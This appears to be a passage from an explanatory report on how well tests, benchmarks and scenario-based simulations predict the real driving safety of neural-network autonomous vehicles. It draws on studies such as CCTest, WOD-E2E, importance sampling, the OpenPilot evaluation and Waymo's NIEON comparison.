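A test of one skill is evidence about another only if candidates who pass it have the other skill more often than those who fail. We know from long experience which skills go together in people, but there are far fewer driving networks to compare, and thousands of cars running the same software count as one candidate.

Geirhos and colleagues warn against the "same strategy assumption", the belief that anything that performs like a human must be using a human method. They describe rats that found their way through a maze by smelling the paint, though they seemed to be using subtle differences in colour, which rats see poorly. Similarly, a car that stops correctly for ten school buses may have responded to their lights, their colour or the traffic around them. An examiner therefore has to test why a DNN stopped, rather than take the reason for granted as with a human driver.

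The 50 copies of ResNet-50 provide a small test of whether a network that does well on one kind of image also does well on others. D'Amour and colleagues found only weak correlations between a copy's accuracy on ordinary photographs and its accuracy on altered ones, and between its accuracy on one kind of alteration and on another. All the confidence intervals included zero. For example, a copy that was unusually good with pixelated images was not reliably good with blurred ones.

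A network's abilities may still be related. The 50 copies had almost the same ordinary score, so that score could predict little about differences in their other scores. The larger BiT network was better than ResNet-50 on ordinary photographs and on every kind of altered one. A large difference in overall ability can therefore help predict differences in specific abilities when a small one does not, much as an exam can separate a beginner from an experienced driver but not rank two experienced drivers by how well they handle floods.

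People can also pass tests by using shortcuts. Geirhos and colleagues describe a history student who memorises a chapter without understanding it and gets a good mark in a multiple-choice exam. An examiner who suspects this can ask an unfamiliar question. Driving examiners rarely need to do this, because few candidates can get through real traffic by memorising the route.

### How an update can remove an ability

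Further training on motorway driving can make a neural network worse at responding to a school bus, though motorway practice seldom does this to people. The network uses the same weights in many different situations, so if engineers continue training it only on new examples, the changes that help with those can damage its performance on old ones. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. Including the old examples reduces the problem but does not guarantee that the network keeps every ability, because training still minimises the average error across all examples.

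Suppose an old version responds wrongly in 2% of all test situations. A new version does better in a common situation and much worse in a rare one:

| | Share of the test | Old version fails | New version fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common situation | 10% | 2% | 1% |
| Rare situation | 0.1% | 2% | 50% |
| Everything else | 89.9% | 2% | 2% |
| **All situations** | **100%** | **2.00%** | **1.95%** |

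In this invented example, the new version passes any test based only on whether the average improved. A developer who chose it would replace a system that nearly always handled the rare situation with one that gets it wrong half the time.

An update can also make driving worse without changing the network. When Bojarski and colleagues improved the controller that turned PilotNet's planned path into steering, the car followed the path more closely, which exposed faults in the planning and made overall performance worse for a while. Similarly, Waymo's school bus fault in 2025 arose when a new prediction method brought out a harmful effect of older features.

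The usual protection is a regression test, in which engineers rerun a fixed collection of old situations on every new release and check each result separately. This can catch the loss in the table if the rare situation is in the collection, but engineers can only add situations they know the old version handled well.

### The case for more carry-over

Networks do more than memorise separate situations. In image recognition, models that are more accurate on data similar to their training data are often more accurate on data that differs from it too, a pattern researchers call "accuracy on the line". D'Amour and colleagues acknowledge earlier work in which larger models and datasets improved results on a wide range of stress tests, and these improvements closely tracked those on ordinary tests. If driving networks follow the same pattern, a much better average is evidence that a system will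 also handle unfamiliar scenes better.

Driving models improve predictably with scale. In *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning*, Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained models at Waymo on about 447,000 hours of driving by human safety drivers. The recordings included construction zones, road closures and emergency vehicles. From five seconds of history, the models predicted how the car and nearby road users would move over the next 11 seconds. The error fell along a power law, meaning that each doubling of computing power reduced it by about the same proportion. Results also improved in closed-loop simulation, where a model's mistakes affect the situations it faces next.

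Baniodeh and colleagues also found that, for the same computing budget, the best language model would be about 50 times larger than the best driving model. They suspect this is partly because driving models need more examples to learn the less common kinds of driving. So scale helps, but much of the benefit may come from rare situations in the data, and what a model learns from common situations may carry over to rare ones less than the smooth curve suggests.

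Training in a closed loop may help even more. *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (2026) compares how an imitation model and a model trained by reinforcement learning handle new scenarios. In reinforcement learning, a model tries out actions in a simulator and is rewarded for good results. The imitation model's gains levelled off after about 20,000 training scenes. The reinforcement-learning model collided and left the road much less often, and it covered 99% of the distance to its goal on average. It had practised in situations created by its own actions, so it had a chance to learn how to recover.

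That 99% is an average, so it could mean that every car stopped slightly short of its goal, or that one car in a hundred never set off.

The most direct evidence of carry-over comes from Zheng and colleagues, who trained a network without two of their 23 scenario types and then tested it on them. The two were steering around an obstacle on a highway and waiting to turn. With 50,000 training examples of other situations, the network did worse on the missing types than on similar ones it had trained on. With 2 million, the gap was considerably smaller, and the network handled highway obstacles better than the similar situations in its training data. Zheng and colleagues conclude that it had combined two skills it had already learned, driving fast and steering around obstacles at low speed.

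The network did carry over what it had learned to a situation class it had never trained on, but the result covers only two classes, both made of familiar parts, and comes from open-loop tests. In 100 closed-loop simulations, more data steadily improved navigation and efficiency, but the gains in safety slowed and the score for obeying traffic rules rose unevenly. Zheng and colleagues explain that imitation learning doesn't give the network the rules directly, so it has to infer them from examples. The network would have to learn to stop for a school bus in this way.

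There is also good evidence of transfer to new places. Naumann and colleagues kept their training and test regions completely separate, so all the errors in the first table are for roads that were not in the training data, and they still fell as that data grew. But the researchers also gave both sets similar proportions of motorways, city streets, night driving and snow. The test therefore shows that the network can handle new streets under familiar conditions, but not that it can handle new kinds of situation. Similarly, both Waymo's low crash rate and its trouble with school buses carried over to Atlanta.

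Improvement is also harder to predict for particular manoeuvres than for driving overall. Naumann and colleagues fitted formulas to networks trained on up to 2,048 hours of data, then used them to predict how much data further improvements would take. For all driving together, the formula predicted that 4,793 hours would be enough to reach an error that actually took 8,192. The predictions were 2,789 hours for turns and 10,000 for lane changes. Even a developer whose formula fits average performance very well could underestimate the data needed for turns by a factor of three, and turns are far more common than flooded roads.

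Driving models that reason in language might do better with rare rules. A large body of training text probably includes the school bus rule, even if the model's driving data contain few school buses. If the model recognises the bus, recalls the rule and acts on it, a single sentence stating the rule could cover every school bus, as it does for a human learner. Zheng and colleagues leave models that combine vision, language and action to future work, so their scaling results do not settle whether this happens.

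A model that can explain the school bus rule would still have to recognize the bus, and its stated reason would have to be what actually controls the car. Geirhos and colleagues report that BERT, an early language model, could beat chance at identifying sound arguments by looking for the word "not". Today's models are far more capable, so that result is out of date, but a correct explanation of the rule is still weak evidence that the car will stop.

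### When carry-over is a reasonable expectation

The evidence suggests that success carries over quite well when a new situation combines familiar parts and calls for a familiar response. A car that has driven well on thousands of streets will probably manage the next ordinary street, and one that can steer around obstacles and can drive fast may well be able to do both at once. Carry-over is more likely if the cues the network relies on are still present, if it has practised recovering from its own errors, and if the software has not changed since the tests. A large improvement in average performance is also some evidence of improvement in other situations. But none of this is enough to calculate how often the system would fail in a type of situation that nobody has tested.

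Carry-over can even be harmful when a situation looks familiar but calls for an unusual response. A car should nearly always stop at a red light, so the better a network has learned this, the more likely it may be to ignore a police officer waving it through. Similarly, a car can carefully pass most stopped buses, but a network that has learned to do so may also pass a stopped school bus, which is dangerous.

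## Do scores on driving benchmarks predict how a system drives?

Most researchers don't have a fleet of cars, so they mostly judge driving software by benchmarks. Some benchmarks score only perception, some compare the system's planned path with a recorded human drive, and some let the system drive in a simulator. A high score on any of these may not indicate good driving. Even when it does, the score, like a crash rate, is usually an average over many kinds of situation.

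### Perception scores

Average precision gives a child at the kerb no more weight than a distant parked car, and overlap scores have a similar weakness. The usual overlap score, intersection over union, takes the area that the network marks as an object and the object's true area, then divides the area they share by the total area they cover. A school bus's stop arm is a tiny part of the bus's image, so a network could miss the arm and still score almost perfectly.

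Abrecht and colleagues call such evaluation "safety-agnostic". They also describe detectors that find an object in one video frame and lose it in the next, which an average can also hide. A detector that processes ten frames a second might find the child in 90 frames out of 100. If the ten misses are scattered, software that tracks objects over time can fill the gaps, but if they come in a row, the car does not detect the child for a whole second, in which it travels 10 metres at 36 km/h.

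The remedy Abrecht and colleagues propose is to use metrics that reflect how much each object matters for safety. In the simplest version, each object gets a weight wᵢ, and dᵢ is 1 if the detector finds the object and 0 if it does not:

weighted recall = Σ wᵢdᵢ ÷ Σ wᵢ

Suppose ten objects are in view: a child with a weight of 1 and nine distant parked cars with a weight of 0.02 each. A detector that misses one car scores 98%, and one that misses the child scores 15%. Without the weights, both would score 90%.

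Setting the weights by hand is awkward because an object's importance depends on what the car is about to do. A parked car 80 metres away matters a good deal if the robotaxi plans to pull in behind it. A planning-aware metric avoids the problem by running the same planner twice, once on the true scene and once on the scene as the detector reported it:

planning error = average distance between the two planned paths

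If the detector misses a distant parked car, the two paths are usually identical and the error is zero. If it misses a child in the road, one path stops and the other carries on, and after three seconds they may be 20 metres apart.

The result depends on the planner, though. A planner that never slows down for children would produce no planning error when the detector misses a child. Averaging the planning error over a million ordinary scenes would again produce an overall statistic that doesn't predict how the system handles a particular situation.

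### Comparing plans with recorded drives

An end-to-end network may have no separate detector to score, so researchers often use an open-loop test, which compares the network's steering or planned path with a human driver's.

In *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models*, Codevilla, López and colleagues (2018) tested how well a network's steering error on recorded drives predicts its driving. They trained 45 networks to steer in CARLA, an open driving simulator, varying the training data, the number of layers and the training method. They measured each network's mean squared steering error on recorded drives, then had it attempt 25 trips in a simulated town that was not in its training data. Among the half of the networks with the lower error, the correlation between steering error and success had a strength of 0.39, where 1 would mean perfect prediction.

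Three of their networks had almost exactly the same error in the new town:

| Network | Mean squared steering error | Trips completed, out of 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on one camera, without practice at recovering from disturbances | 0.0066 | 1 |
| Trained on data as recorded, mostly straight driving | 0.0065 | 9 |
| Trained on data balanced between straight driving and turns | 0.0066 | 14 |

Codevilla and colleagues also compared two networks with similar average errors on recorded drives. One crashed in every trial, usually because it turned at the wrong moment or in the wrong direction. The other completed most of its trips. The first network's steering record includes one very large error in the middle of a turn. A few bad frames are enough to cause a crash, but they hardly change the average error.

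Two changes to the open-loop test each raised the correlation considerably. It rose to 0.77 when the researchers added recordings from two side cameras, which show roughly what the car would see if it were pointing the wrong way. With only the front camera, it rose to 0.65 when they ignored small steering errors and checked only whether the network chose left, right or straight on.

The networks in this study were small, dated from 2018, and controlled only the steering. The simulator's expert driver worked the accelerator and brakes, so the study could not have detected a failure to stop for a school bus. Codevilla and colleagues expected the weak correlation to hold on real roads but were unsure about the details.

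They also tested how well three existing networks could predict from real dashboard video whether the driver would accelerate, brake, turn left or turn right. The best network was right 83.3% of the time and the worst 78.0%. On straight stretches the two were nearly equal, at 90.4% and 90.0%. In turns, the best was right 50.7% of the time and the worst 32.4%.

As with the networks of Naumann and colleagues, more training data can improve a planner's open-loop score much faster than its driving. Vitelli, Chang and colleagues (*SafetyNet*, 2021) trained a planner on driving in San Francisco and Palo Alto. Increasing the data from 5 to 300 hours cut its average distance from the human driver's path over four seconds from 2.52 to 1.18 metres. Collisions in simulation fell slowly, and the planner trained on 300 hours still had 91.5 per 1,000 miles, counting any approach within 5 centimetres as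 a collision.

The team then added handwritten checks that replace any plan that would cause a collision or break a traffic rule. Collisions fell to 4.6 per 1,000 miles. This was the largest safety improvement in the study, but the open-loop error did not reflect it because the network had not changed. The checks also made the car more timid, and it fell well behind the human driver's pace about 30% more often.

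### Good scores without looking at the road

nuScenes is a well-known driving dataset that researchers built for perception and later used to test planning. Xu, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *WOD-E2E*, cite studies in which simple programs did well on it by extending the car's recent movement, without using the camera images at all.

Like a network that repeats its last action, such a program is right most of the time, sometimes even when the car is approaching a school bus. Suppose a human driver travelling at 10 metres per second has begun to brake for a stopped bus 25 metres ahead, slowing by 2.5 metres per second every second. A program that receives only the car's recent speeds can predict that the braking will continue and that the car will stop after four seconds and 20 metres, just short of the bus. It would score almost perfectly without detecting the bus. If the program were driving,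 however, it would have no human braking to continue, so it would not slow down for the bus.

### Do larger models fix the mismatch?

Seo and Joa (2026), in *How Much Should a VLA Trust Its Reasoning?*, report both kinds of result for a much more capable model, Alpamayo 1.5, which writes brief reasoning about the scene before it plans a path. They varied how strongly that reasoning influences the path, from not at all (0) to the normal setting (1), and also trained a controller that chooses the strength at each step of the planning. They tested all versions in Alpasim, a simulator that reconstructs real drives, first by comparing plans with the recorded path and then by letting the model drive.

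| Influence of the reasoning | Open-loop error | Simulated drives passed, out of 300 | Collisions at fault | Composite driving score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.13 | 243 | 21 | 0.638 |
| 0.5 | 1.05 | 254 | 10 | 0.691 |
| 1 (normal) | 1.17 | 252 | 13 | 0.695 |
| Chosen at each step | 0.98 | 262 | 7 | 0.712 |

The model's open-loop error is slightly lower when it ignores its own reasoning, but it drives worse in that setting than in any other in the table. The gap between 21 and 13 collisions could partly be luck, since each version drove each scene only once. However, the version with the lowest open-loop error also drove best. A developer could reasonably use an open-loop test to pick promising versions, but would need to let them drive before choosing between versions with similar scores.

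### One score for a whole drive

Closed-loop benchmarks let the system steer, which removes the weakness of open-loop tests. They then usually combine everything that happened into one composite score. Li, Sifakis and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Four End-to-End AI Autopilots Using CCTest*, explain how the first version of the CARLA Leaderboard, a widely used public benchmark, does this for each route:

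score = R × P

The score for a route is R × P, where R is the percentage of the route that the car completed. P starts at 1, and each violation multiplies it by a penalty: 0.50 for hitting a pedestrian, 0.60 for hitting a vehicle, 0.65 for hitting a fixed object, 0.70 for running a red light and 0.80 for running a stop sign. A car that finishes its route but hits a pedestrian and runs a red light scores 100 × 0.50 × 0.70 = 35. The benchmark averages the scores of all routes.

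Three invented systems show how different kinds of driving can earn the same average over ten routes:

| System | What it does | Route scores | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Hits a pedestrian on two routes | 50 twice, 100 eight times | 90 |
| B | Runs a stop sign on five routes | 80 five times, 100 five times | 90 |
| C | Breaks no rules but stalls nine-tenths of the way along every route | 90 ten times | 90 |

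A fourth system that drove past every stopped school bus could score 100, because the list contains no penalty for that.

Li and colleagues found a near-tie of this kind among real systems when they tested four research autopilots on four sets of routes. On Longest6, a set of 36 routes, two of the autopilots, MILE and LMDrive, scored 19.3 and 19.5. MILE completed 91% of the distance on average but had an accident in 55 of the 116 places where a pedestrian steps into the road. LMDrive had no accidents at those places, but it completed only 24% of the distance, so it can't have reached most of them. It left the assigned route on 18 routes and got stuck on 17.

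Li and colleagues warn that some pedestrian accidents are hard to avoid, because the simulated pedestrians walk at a constant speed and can walk into the side of the car. But at the same 116 places, InterFuser had only four accidents and Transfuser only two, so MILE could probably have avoided most of its accidents.

The composite score does reflect large differences between systems. InterFuser came first and Transfuser second on all four sets of routes. On Longest6 they scored 55.8 and 51.2, well ahead of the other two. But Transfuser was weak at following other vehicles, which its second place doesn't show. It caused 15 accidents while doing so on Longest6, and none of the other systems caused more than three.

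A system's score also depends on the routes. The same MILE software scored 10.0 on one set of routes and 65.9 on another. The sets contain different situations, and the routes in the second set are about half as long. Length alone affects the score because the penalties multiply. A car that runs one red light per kilometre scores 70 on a one-kilometre route and 49 on a two-kilometre route.

A system's score on the benchmark also drops when other cars cause accidents. Background cars caused about a quarter of the accidents that Li and colleagues examined in ordinary simulated traffic, and those accidents lowered the score as much as the ones the system caused.

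Combining different measures into the score would not solve the problem, because the measures also disagree with one another. In the experiments by Codevilla and colleagues, the share of each trip that a network completed had a correlation of only 0.44 with the distance it drove between violations. *A Diversity Analysis of Safety Metrics Comparing Vehicle Performance* (Singh, Weng and colleagues, 2023) compared 33 published safety metrics, including time-to-collision, on the same recordings of cars following other cars. Agreement between pairs of metrics averaged 0.65, on a scale from 0 (complete disagreement) to 1 (complete agreement). Following the car ahead is about the simplest situation in traffic, so agreement may well be lower in more complicated ones.

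### The same four autopilots in tighter spots

Li and colleagues also tested the four autopilots with their own method, critical configuration testing (CCTest), which replaces long routes with a few seconds of driving from an awkward starting position. In the merging test, for example, the car is about to join a main road while a second car approaches on that road and a third is stopped further along it.

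The researchers first measure how quickly each autopilot brakes and accelerates. From this they calculate how far away the approaching car must be for the merge to be safe:

distance ≥ B(v) + v × T

Here v is the approaching car's speed, B(v) is the distance that car needs to brake to a stop, and T is the time the merging car takes to get through the merge. If the distance is shorter, the merging car should wait. It always starts far enough back to stop. The same autopilot drives both moving cars, so the autopilot is to blame for any crash.

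InterFuser had the best Leaderboard scores and no recorded merging accidents there. CCTest had InterFuser approach the merge at 4 metres per second and varied the distance to the other moving car. It tested each distance 65 times, with the stationary car in 13 different places at least 40 metres away.

| Distance of the approaching car from the merge | Crashes in 65 runs |
|---|---|
| 4.2 m | 20 |
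| 5 m | 3 |
| 7.5 m | 64 |
| 10 m | 0 |

At 5 metres InterFuser nearly always waited, and at 10 metres it merged safely every time. At 7.5 metres it pulled out when it should have waited, and the other car ran into it. Leaderboard traffic starts from random positions, so a car could complete many merges there without meeting this gap. The average crash rate over random merges would be low even if a crash were almost certain at one distance.

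Factors other than the approaching car's distance also mattered. All four autopilots sometimes failed a test after passing a harder version of it. For instance, when the approaching car was 25 metres away, InterFuser crashed once with the stationary car 280 metres away, but merged safely every time with the stationary car much closer.

The results differ a great deal by situation. All four autopilots could merge safely in at least some of the tests. Three were so cautious about changing lanes that they stayed in their own lane even when the next one was clear. None ever waited safely at a yield sign. When a traffic light turned yellow, Transfuser always stopped, while InterFuser and MILE always kept going.

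In the traffic-light test, a car must judge whether it can clear the junction in time. InterFuser and MILE did well because driving on was usually the right choice for them. But when Li and colleagues tested them with a light that was already red, both drove through it. They seem to have passed the harder test because they didn't respond to the light at all. CCTest alone would not have revealed this, since it tests only close decisions. The Leaderboard, which includes ordinary junctions, did record cars running lights that had been red for some time.

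These results are weak evidence about today's robotaxis, because the four autopilots are research systems with top speeds between 14 and 23 km/h and all the tests took place in one simulator. Li and colleagues also found that four conventional modular autopilots failed about as often overall, so the problem is not limited to end-to-end networks. The comparison is better evidence about benchmarks, because the same software performed quite differently in two tests in which it controlled the car.

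### Benchmarks made of rare situations

Most recorded driving is uneventful, so a benchmark that samples it at random contains few difficult situations. Xu and colleagues built Waymo's WOD-E2E dataset to correct this. Their software sorts driving logs into eleven categories, including construction zones, special vehicles and unexpected objects such as animals or furniture on the road. When they tried it on 6.4 million miles of driving, it picked out 6,888 miles (about 0.1%), and human reviewers kept roughly 30% of those. The published dataset has 4,021 short segments.

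WOD-E2E is still open-loop, but it has a better measure than distance from the recorded path. Suppose a sofa is lying in the lane and the human driver passed it 2 metres to the left. A plan to pass it 2 metres to the right is also good, but is 4 metres from the recorded path. A plan to drive straight into the sofa is only 2 metres from the recorded path, so it scores better on distance. In WOD-E2E, experts rate three possible five-second paths for each scene from 0 to 10, and the system's score depends on how closely its plan matches the paths they rated highly. Passing the sofa on either side can then earn a good score.

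Xu and colleagues also criticise NAVSIM, another recent benchmark, which uses recorded data to estimate what would happen if the car followed its plan while everyone else moved as they did in the recording. Its score gives a lot of weight to progress, comfort and time-to-collision. They object that time-to-collision is hard to define for a flock of birds, and that a car may have to brake uncomfortably hard or leave the road slightly to avoid an accident. They are promoting a rival benchmark, but their objection is sound for emergencies, where a good response can score poorly on ordinary measures of driving quality.

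In October 2026, Seo and Joa reported that Alpamayo 1.5 with their controller scored 8.135 on WOD-E2E's hidden test. By their count, the ten best previously published methods scored between 7.84 and 8.079.

The overall score is the average of the scores for the eleven categories. This is better than averaging over miles because a rare category counts as much as a common one. But a system could have the 0.056-point lead and still do much worse in one category. For example, it could gain 0.2 points in each of ten categories and lose nearly 1.4 in the eleventh, which might be special vehicles. Seo and Joa's comparison of methods gives only the overall averages.

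A score of 8.1 is an average across scenes, not a success rate. A system could get it by planning paths that score 8.1 in every scene, or paths that score 9 in four scenes out of five and 4.5 in the fifth.

Choosing rare situations for a benchmark is also an imperfect way to choose difficult ones. To compare their dataset, WOD-E2E, with older ones, Xu and colleagues had a language model rate how unusual each scene was from the front camera's images. WOD-E2E was rated by far the most unusual. But a flock of birds looks unusual and may require only gentle braking, while InterFuser's fatal gap of 7.5 metres would have looked ordinary in a photograph.

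Human ratings may track driving better than distance from a recording does. In Seo and Joa's tests on Waymo scenes, reducing the influence of the model's reasoning from 1 to 0.25 lowered the rated score from 8.24 to 8.14. This agrees with the simulated drives, in which the model did worse without its reasoning, but not with the distance measure, on which the model did better without it. This is only weak evidence, because the scenes and exact settings differed.

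Evidence from real roads is scarcer. Seo and Joa ran all their driving tests in a simulator, so their lead does not show that their system would do better on a street. Vitelli and colleagues drove a real car through San Francisco, but in those drives they judged the planner by how often the handwritten checks overruled it, so their results do not show whether a better benchmark score would have meant fewer collisions. The clearest comparison so far comes from NVIDIA's PilotNet, whose simulator score kept rising while it became less stable on the road.

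Even if a rated score did predict real driving well, it would cover very few encounters of any one kind. WOD-E2E's hidden test has 1,505 segments, or about 137 per category. Suppose 20 of those in the special-vehicle category showed a stopped school bus, and a system planned correctly for all 20. We could then conclude with 95% confidence only that the system gets fewer than about 14% of such scenes wrong.

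## What can tests of chosen situations show?

A fleet may drive 100,000 miles before it encounters a police officer waving traffic through a red light. A tester can stage that situation in an afternoon or simulate thousands of versions of it overnight. Scenario-based testing directly measures how often the system fails in that situation, which a crash total cannot do. The result still depends on which cases the tester picks and on whether the system behaves on the road as it did in the test.

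### From a sentence to a test

In PEGASUS, a government-funded project that ran from 2016 to 2019, German carmakers, suppliers and research institutes worked out how to test automated driving on motorways. They described scenarios at three levels, and their terms are now common. A functional scenario describes a situation in words. A logical scenario lists the parameters and their ranges, ideally with how often each value occurs in real traffic. A concrete scenario fixes one value for every parameter, so that a computer or a test crew can run it. The numbers in the table are invented.

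| Level | A car cuts in on a motorway | A pedestrian steps out from behind a parked car |
|---|---|---|
| Functional | A slower car moves from the next lane into the gap ahead | A pedestrian walks into the road from behind a parked car |
| Logical | Own speed 50–75 mph; gap 5–60 m; other car up to 25 mph slower | Own speed 10–30 mph; pedestrian appears 5–40 m ahead, walking at 1–3 m/s |
| Concrete | 65 mph; 20 m; 12 mph slower | 20 mph; 12 m; 2 m/s |

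A tester can build the concrete pedestrian case in a simulator or pull a soft dummy across a test track. On a public road, the tester mostly has to wait for a real pedestrian. Suppose the car takes half a second to start braking and then slows by 7 metres per second every second. It travels 4.5 metres before braking and 5.7 metres while braking, so it stops 1.8 metres short of the pedestrian's path.

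The tester also needs a criterion for passing, such as "no contact". A car could meet that criterion by stopping beside every parked van, so some runs should have nobody stepping out, to check that the car doesn't stop needlessly.

Some cases are impossible to pass. At 30 mph, the same car needs almost 20 metres to stop, so it would reach the pedestrian's path at about 23 mph. In the most extreme cut-in in the table, the other car is 5 metres ahead and 25 mph slower, which leaves less than half a second to respond. Li and colleagues avoid this problem in their critical configuration tests by generating only cases that have a safe response.

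Whether the 30 mph case is impossible depends on where the test begins. If it begins when the pedestrian appears, the car cannot stop in time. If it begins 100 metres earlier, the car can slow down as it approaches the parked cars, and the test measures whether it does.

Ten values for each of the three pedestrian parameters give 1,000 concrete cases. Adding four more parameters with ten values each, such as the light, the rain, the pedestrian's height and the size of the parked car, would give 10 million. To keep track of the parameters, PEGASUS sorted the contents of a scene into layers: the road itself, fixed equipment such as signs, temporary changes such as roadworks, moving objects, weather and light, and digital information. A tester who works through the layers is less likely to overlook a case such as a car cutting in at a lane closure. Testers still have to choose which combinations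 to run, because nobody can run them all.

### Finding rare failures faster

The simplest choice is to draw cases at random, as often as they occur in ordinary traffic. Most of these tests are uneventful. Norden, O'Kelly and Sinha (2019), in *Efficient Black-box Assessment of Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, give the number of random simulations needed to estimate a failure probability p with a relative error of about ε:

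N ≈ (1 − p) ÷ (p × ε²)

For a failure that happens once in 10,000 simulations and an error of 10%, that is about a million simulations.

Importance sampling needs far fewer. The tester deliberately runs too many dangerous cases, then gives each failure a weight that corrects for this. If P(x) is how often case x occurs in ordinary traffic, Q(x) is how often the tester draws it, and F(x) is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, then

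estimated failure rate = (1 ÷ N) × Σ F(xᵢ) × P(xᵢ) ÷ Q(xᵢ)

Suppose one in 1,000 pedestrians who step out does so within 8 metres of the car. A tester runs 1,000 simulations and uses half of them for these close cases.

| | Within 8 m | Further away |
|---|---|---|
| Share in ordinary traffic (P) | 0.1% | 99.9% |
| Share of the tests (Q) | 50% | 50% |
| Weight of each failure (P ÷ Q) | 0.002 | about 2 |
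| Failures in 500 tests | 100 | 0 |
| Contribution to the estimated rate | 0.0002 | 0 |

The estimated failure rate is 0.0002, or one in 5,000. Random testing would have needed about 500,000 simulations to produce 100 failures.

If the car had also failed in one of the 500 distant cases, that failure would have added 0.002 to the estimate, making it eleven times as high. Importance sampling works well only if the tester has a good idea of where the failures are. If they are somewhere else, the estimate can look precise but be far too low.

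The 100 failures in 500 close cases give a conditional failure rate of 20%, which does not depend on how rare such cases are. The same rate would apply in a city where pedestrians appear at close range ten times as often, provided the encounters were otherwise similar.

Adaptive stress testing uses a learning algorithm to search for failures. Researchers developed the method for aircraft collision-avoidance systems, and *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koren, Alsaif and colleagues, 2018) applies it to a simulated car approaching pedestrians at a crosswalk. The algorithm controls the pedestrians' movements and the errors in the car's sensor readings. It gets a reward when the car hits somebody and a penalty for improbable movements, so it learns to find likely ways for a crash to happen. Without the penalty, it might make a pedestrian sprint backwards into the car. Norden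 and colleagues warn that a search for any failure often returns such exotic cases, which don't help engineers decide what to fix first. Even with the penalty, adaptive stress testing does not estimate how often failures happen.

Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, combined a learned search with importance sampling. They trained the simulated cars around the tested vehicle to drive normally most of the time and make a dangerous move only at critical moments. Such moments are so rare that a learning algorithm would normally learn almost nothing from its training data. The researchers therefore removed the uneventful moments and joined the critical ones together, which made the useful information "dense". They then used weights like those in the table to convert crashes in this more dangerous traffic into a crash rate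 for ordinary traffic.

They also drove a real car on test tracks while its software received simulated traffic. They reported that their method was 1,000 to 100,000 times faster than ordinary testing. At that rate, the 275 million miles that Kalra and Paddock calculated would fall to between 2,750 and 275,000. But the method finds only failures that the surrounding cars' driving can provoke. It would not have found the school bus fault unless somebody had added school buses.

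### OpenPilot in sun and rain

In 2019, Norden and colleagues carried out what they called the first independent evaluation of a complete commercial system. They tested OpenPilot, Comma AI's driver-assistance software, which was in more than 4,500 vehicles and had driven over 10 million miles, but nobody had published rigorous statistics on its safety.

In each simulation, the OpenPilot car and five other vehicles drove along a highway for up to ten seconds. The weather, starting positions and other drivers' behaviour varied. The researchers recorded the shortest time-to-collision and counted anything below 0.1 seconds as a failure, whether or not the vehicles touched.

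The search for failures ran in stages. The program ran a batch of random cases, replaced the safest ones with variations on the more dangerous ones, and repeated this with a stricter threshold each time. The probability of a failure is the product of the shares that pass each threshold. For example, if one case in ten passes each of four thresholds, the probability of a failure is one in 10,000, but each stage only has to measure a one-in-ten event. A neural network then learned from these failures to generate more of them, and importance weights corrected the estimate for this oversampling. For dangerous events, this took about a hundredth of the simulations that random testing would have needed for the same precision. For events more common than one in 1,000, random testing was more efficient than the staged search.

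OpenPilot failed in roughly one simulation in 10,000. Each simulation covered about 200 metres, so this is about one failure every 1,250 miles. As a check, the researchers ran about 160,000 random simulations. At this rate, OpenPilot would fail in only about 16 of these, so even the check's estimate of the rate could easily be off by a quarter.

The individual failures would have helped Comma AI more than the rate alone, because they pointed to specific problems. They fell into four groups, according to whether there was sun or rain and whether the difference in speed between the vehicles was small or large. In one crash, low sun blinded the camera. The vision software correctly gave a high uncertainty for the position of the car ahead, but the planning software did not allow for this and accelerated into that car. Like Waymo's school bus fault, this one was in how two parts of the system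 worked together.

The 1,250-mile figure is not an estimate for real roads, and the software has changed a great deal since 2019. The simulator had no radar, which most cars with OpenPilot used at the time to help detect other vehicles, and it left out the system that switches OpenPilot off when the driver stops paying attention. The finding about the planning software is more reliable because it doesn't depend on how often low sun blinds the camera.

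### Comparison with an attentive driver

When a crash is hard to avoid, a tester may want to know whether a good human driver would have done better. Waymo (2022) introduced a model for making this comparison, called NIEON, which stands for "non-impaired, with eyes on the conflict". A conflict is a situation that will end in a crash unless somebody brakes or swerves.

NIEON bases the timing of a driver's reaction on surprise, meaning how far another road user's behaviour departs from what the driver expected. Using the same reaction time for every driver would be simpler, but people react faster when the danger is more urgent, and it is often unclear when the danger began.

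In *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System*, Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues compared the NIEON model with Waymo's system in simulations of fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona. They used 16 conflicts in which another road user did something unexpected. Waymo's system avoided 12 of the crashes and reduced the risk of serious injury by 93%, while NIEON avoided 10 and reduced the risk by 84%.

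A difference of two crashes is small, and all four researchers worked for Waymo. But Waymo's system had the lower injury risk in all 16 cases, which is harder to attribute to luck. NIEON is also a demanding standard in one respect, since it represents an always-attentive driver "that does not exist in the human population", according to Scanlon and colleagues.

In another respect the standard may be too easy. NIEON takes over only when the conflict begins, at the speed and position that Waymo's system had chosen. It therefore benefits if the system approached cautiously, but if the system approached too fast, NIEON is also going too fast and the comparison doesn't reveal the mistake. Scanlon and colleagues, who state this openly, designed the comparison this way because they wanted to measure emergency braking and steering separately from the driving that leads up to an emergency. People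 can easily miss this distinction when a company uses the result to defend its car after a crash.

### The collision in Santa Monica

At about 8:30 a.m. on 23 January 2026, an empty Waymo car hit a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026) gives a preliminary account based on video. The car had just dropped off a passenger in front of the school and turned left. Five vehicles were queuing in the opposite lane. The girl got out of the last one and crossed quickly between it and the large SUV ahead of it. The Waymo car was travelling at 17 mph in a school zone with a 25 mph limit, about 40 feet past the end of a 15 mph zone. It braked but still hit her, causing minor injuries.

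According to Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026), the car slowed from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact. Waymo says that in its "peer-reviewed model", a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph. Waymo does not name the model, which was probably NIEON. The NTSB's account gives no contact speed, so both contact speeds come from Waymo.

The comparison is plausible, though limited. If both drivers braked at 7 metres per second squared, braking about 0.3 seconds earlier would account for the difference between 6 and 14 mph, and a computer can easily react that much faster than a person.

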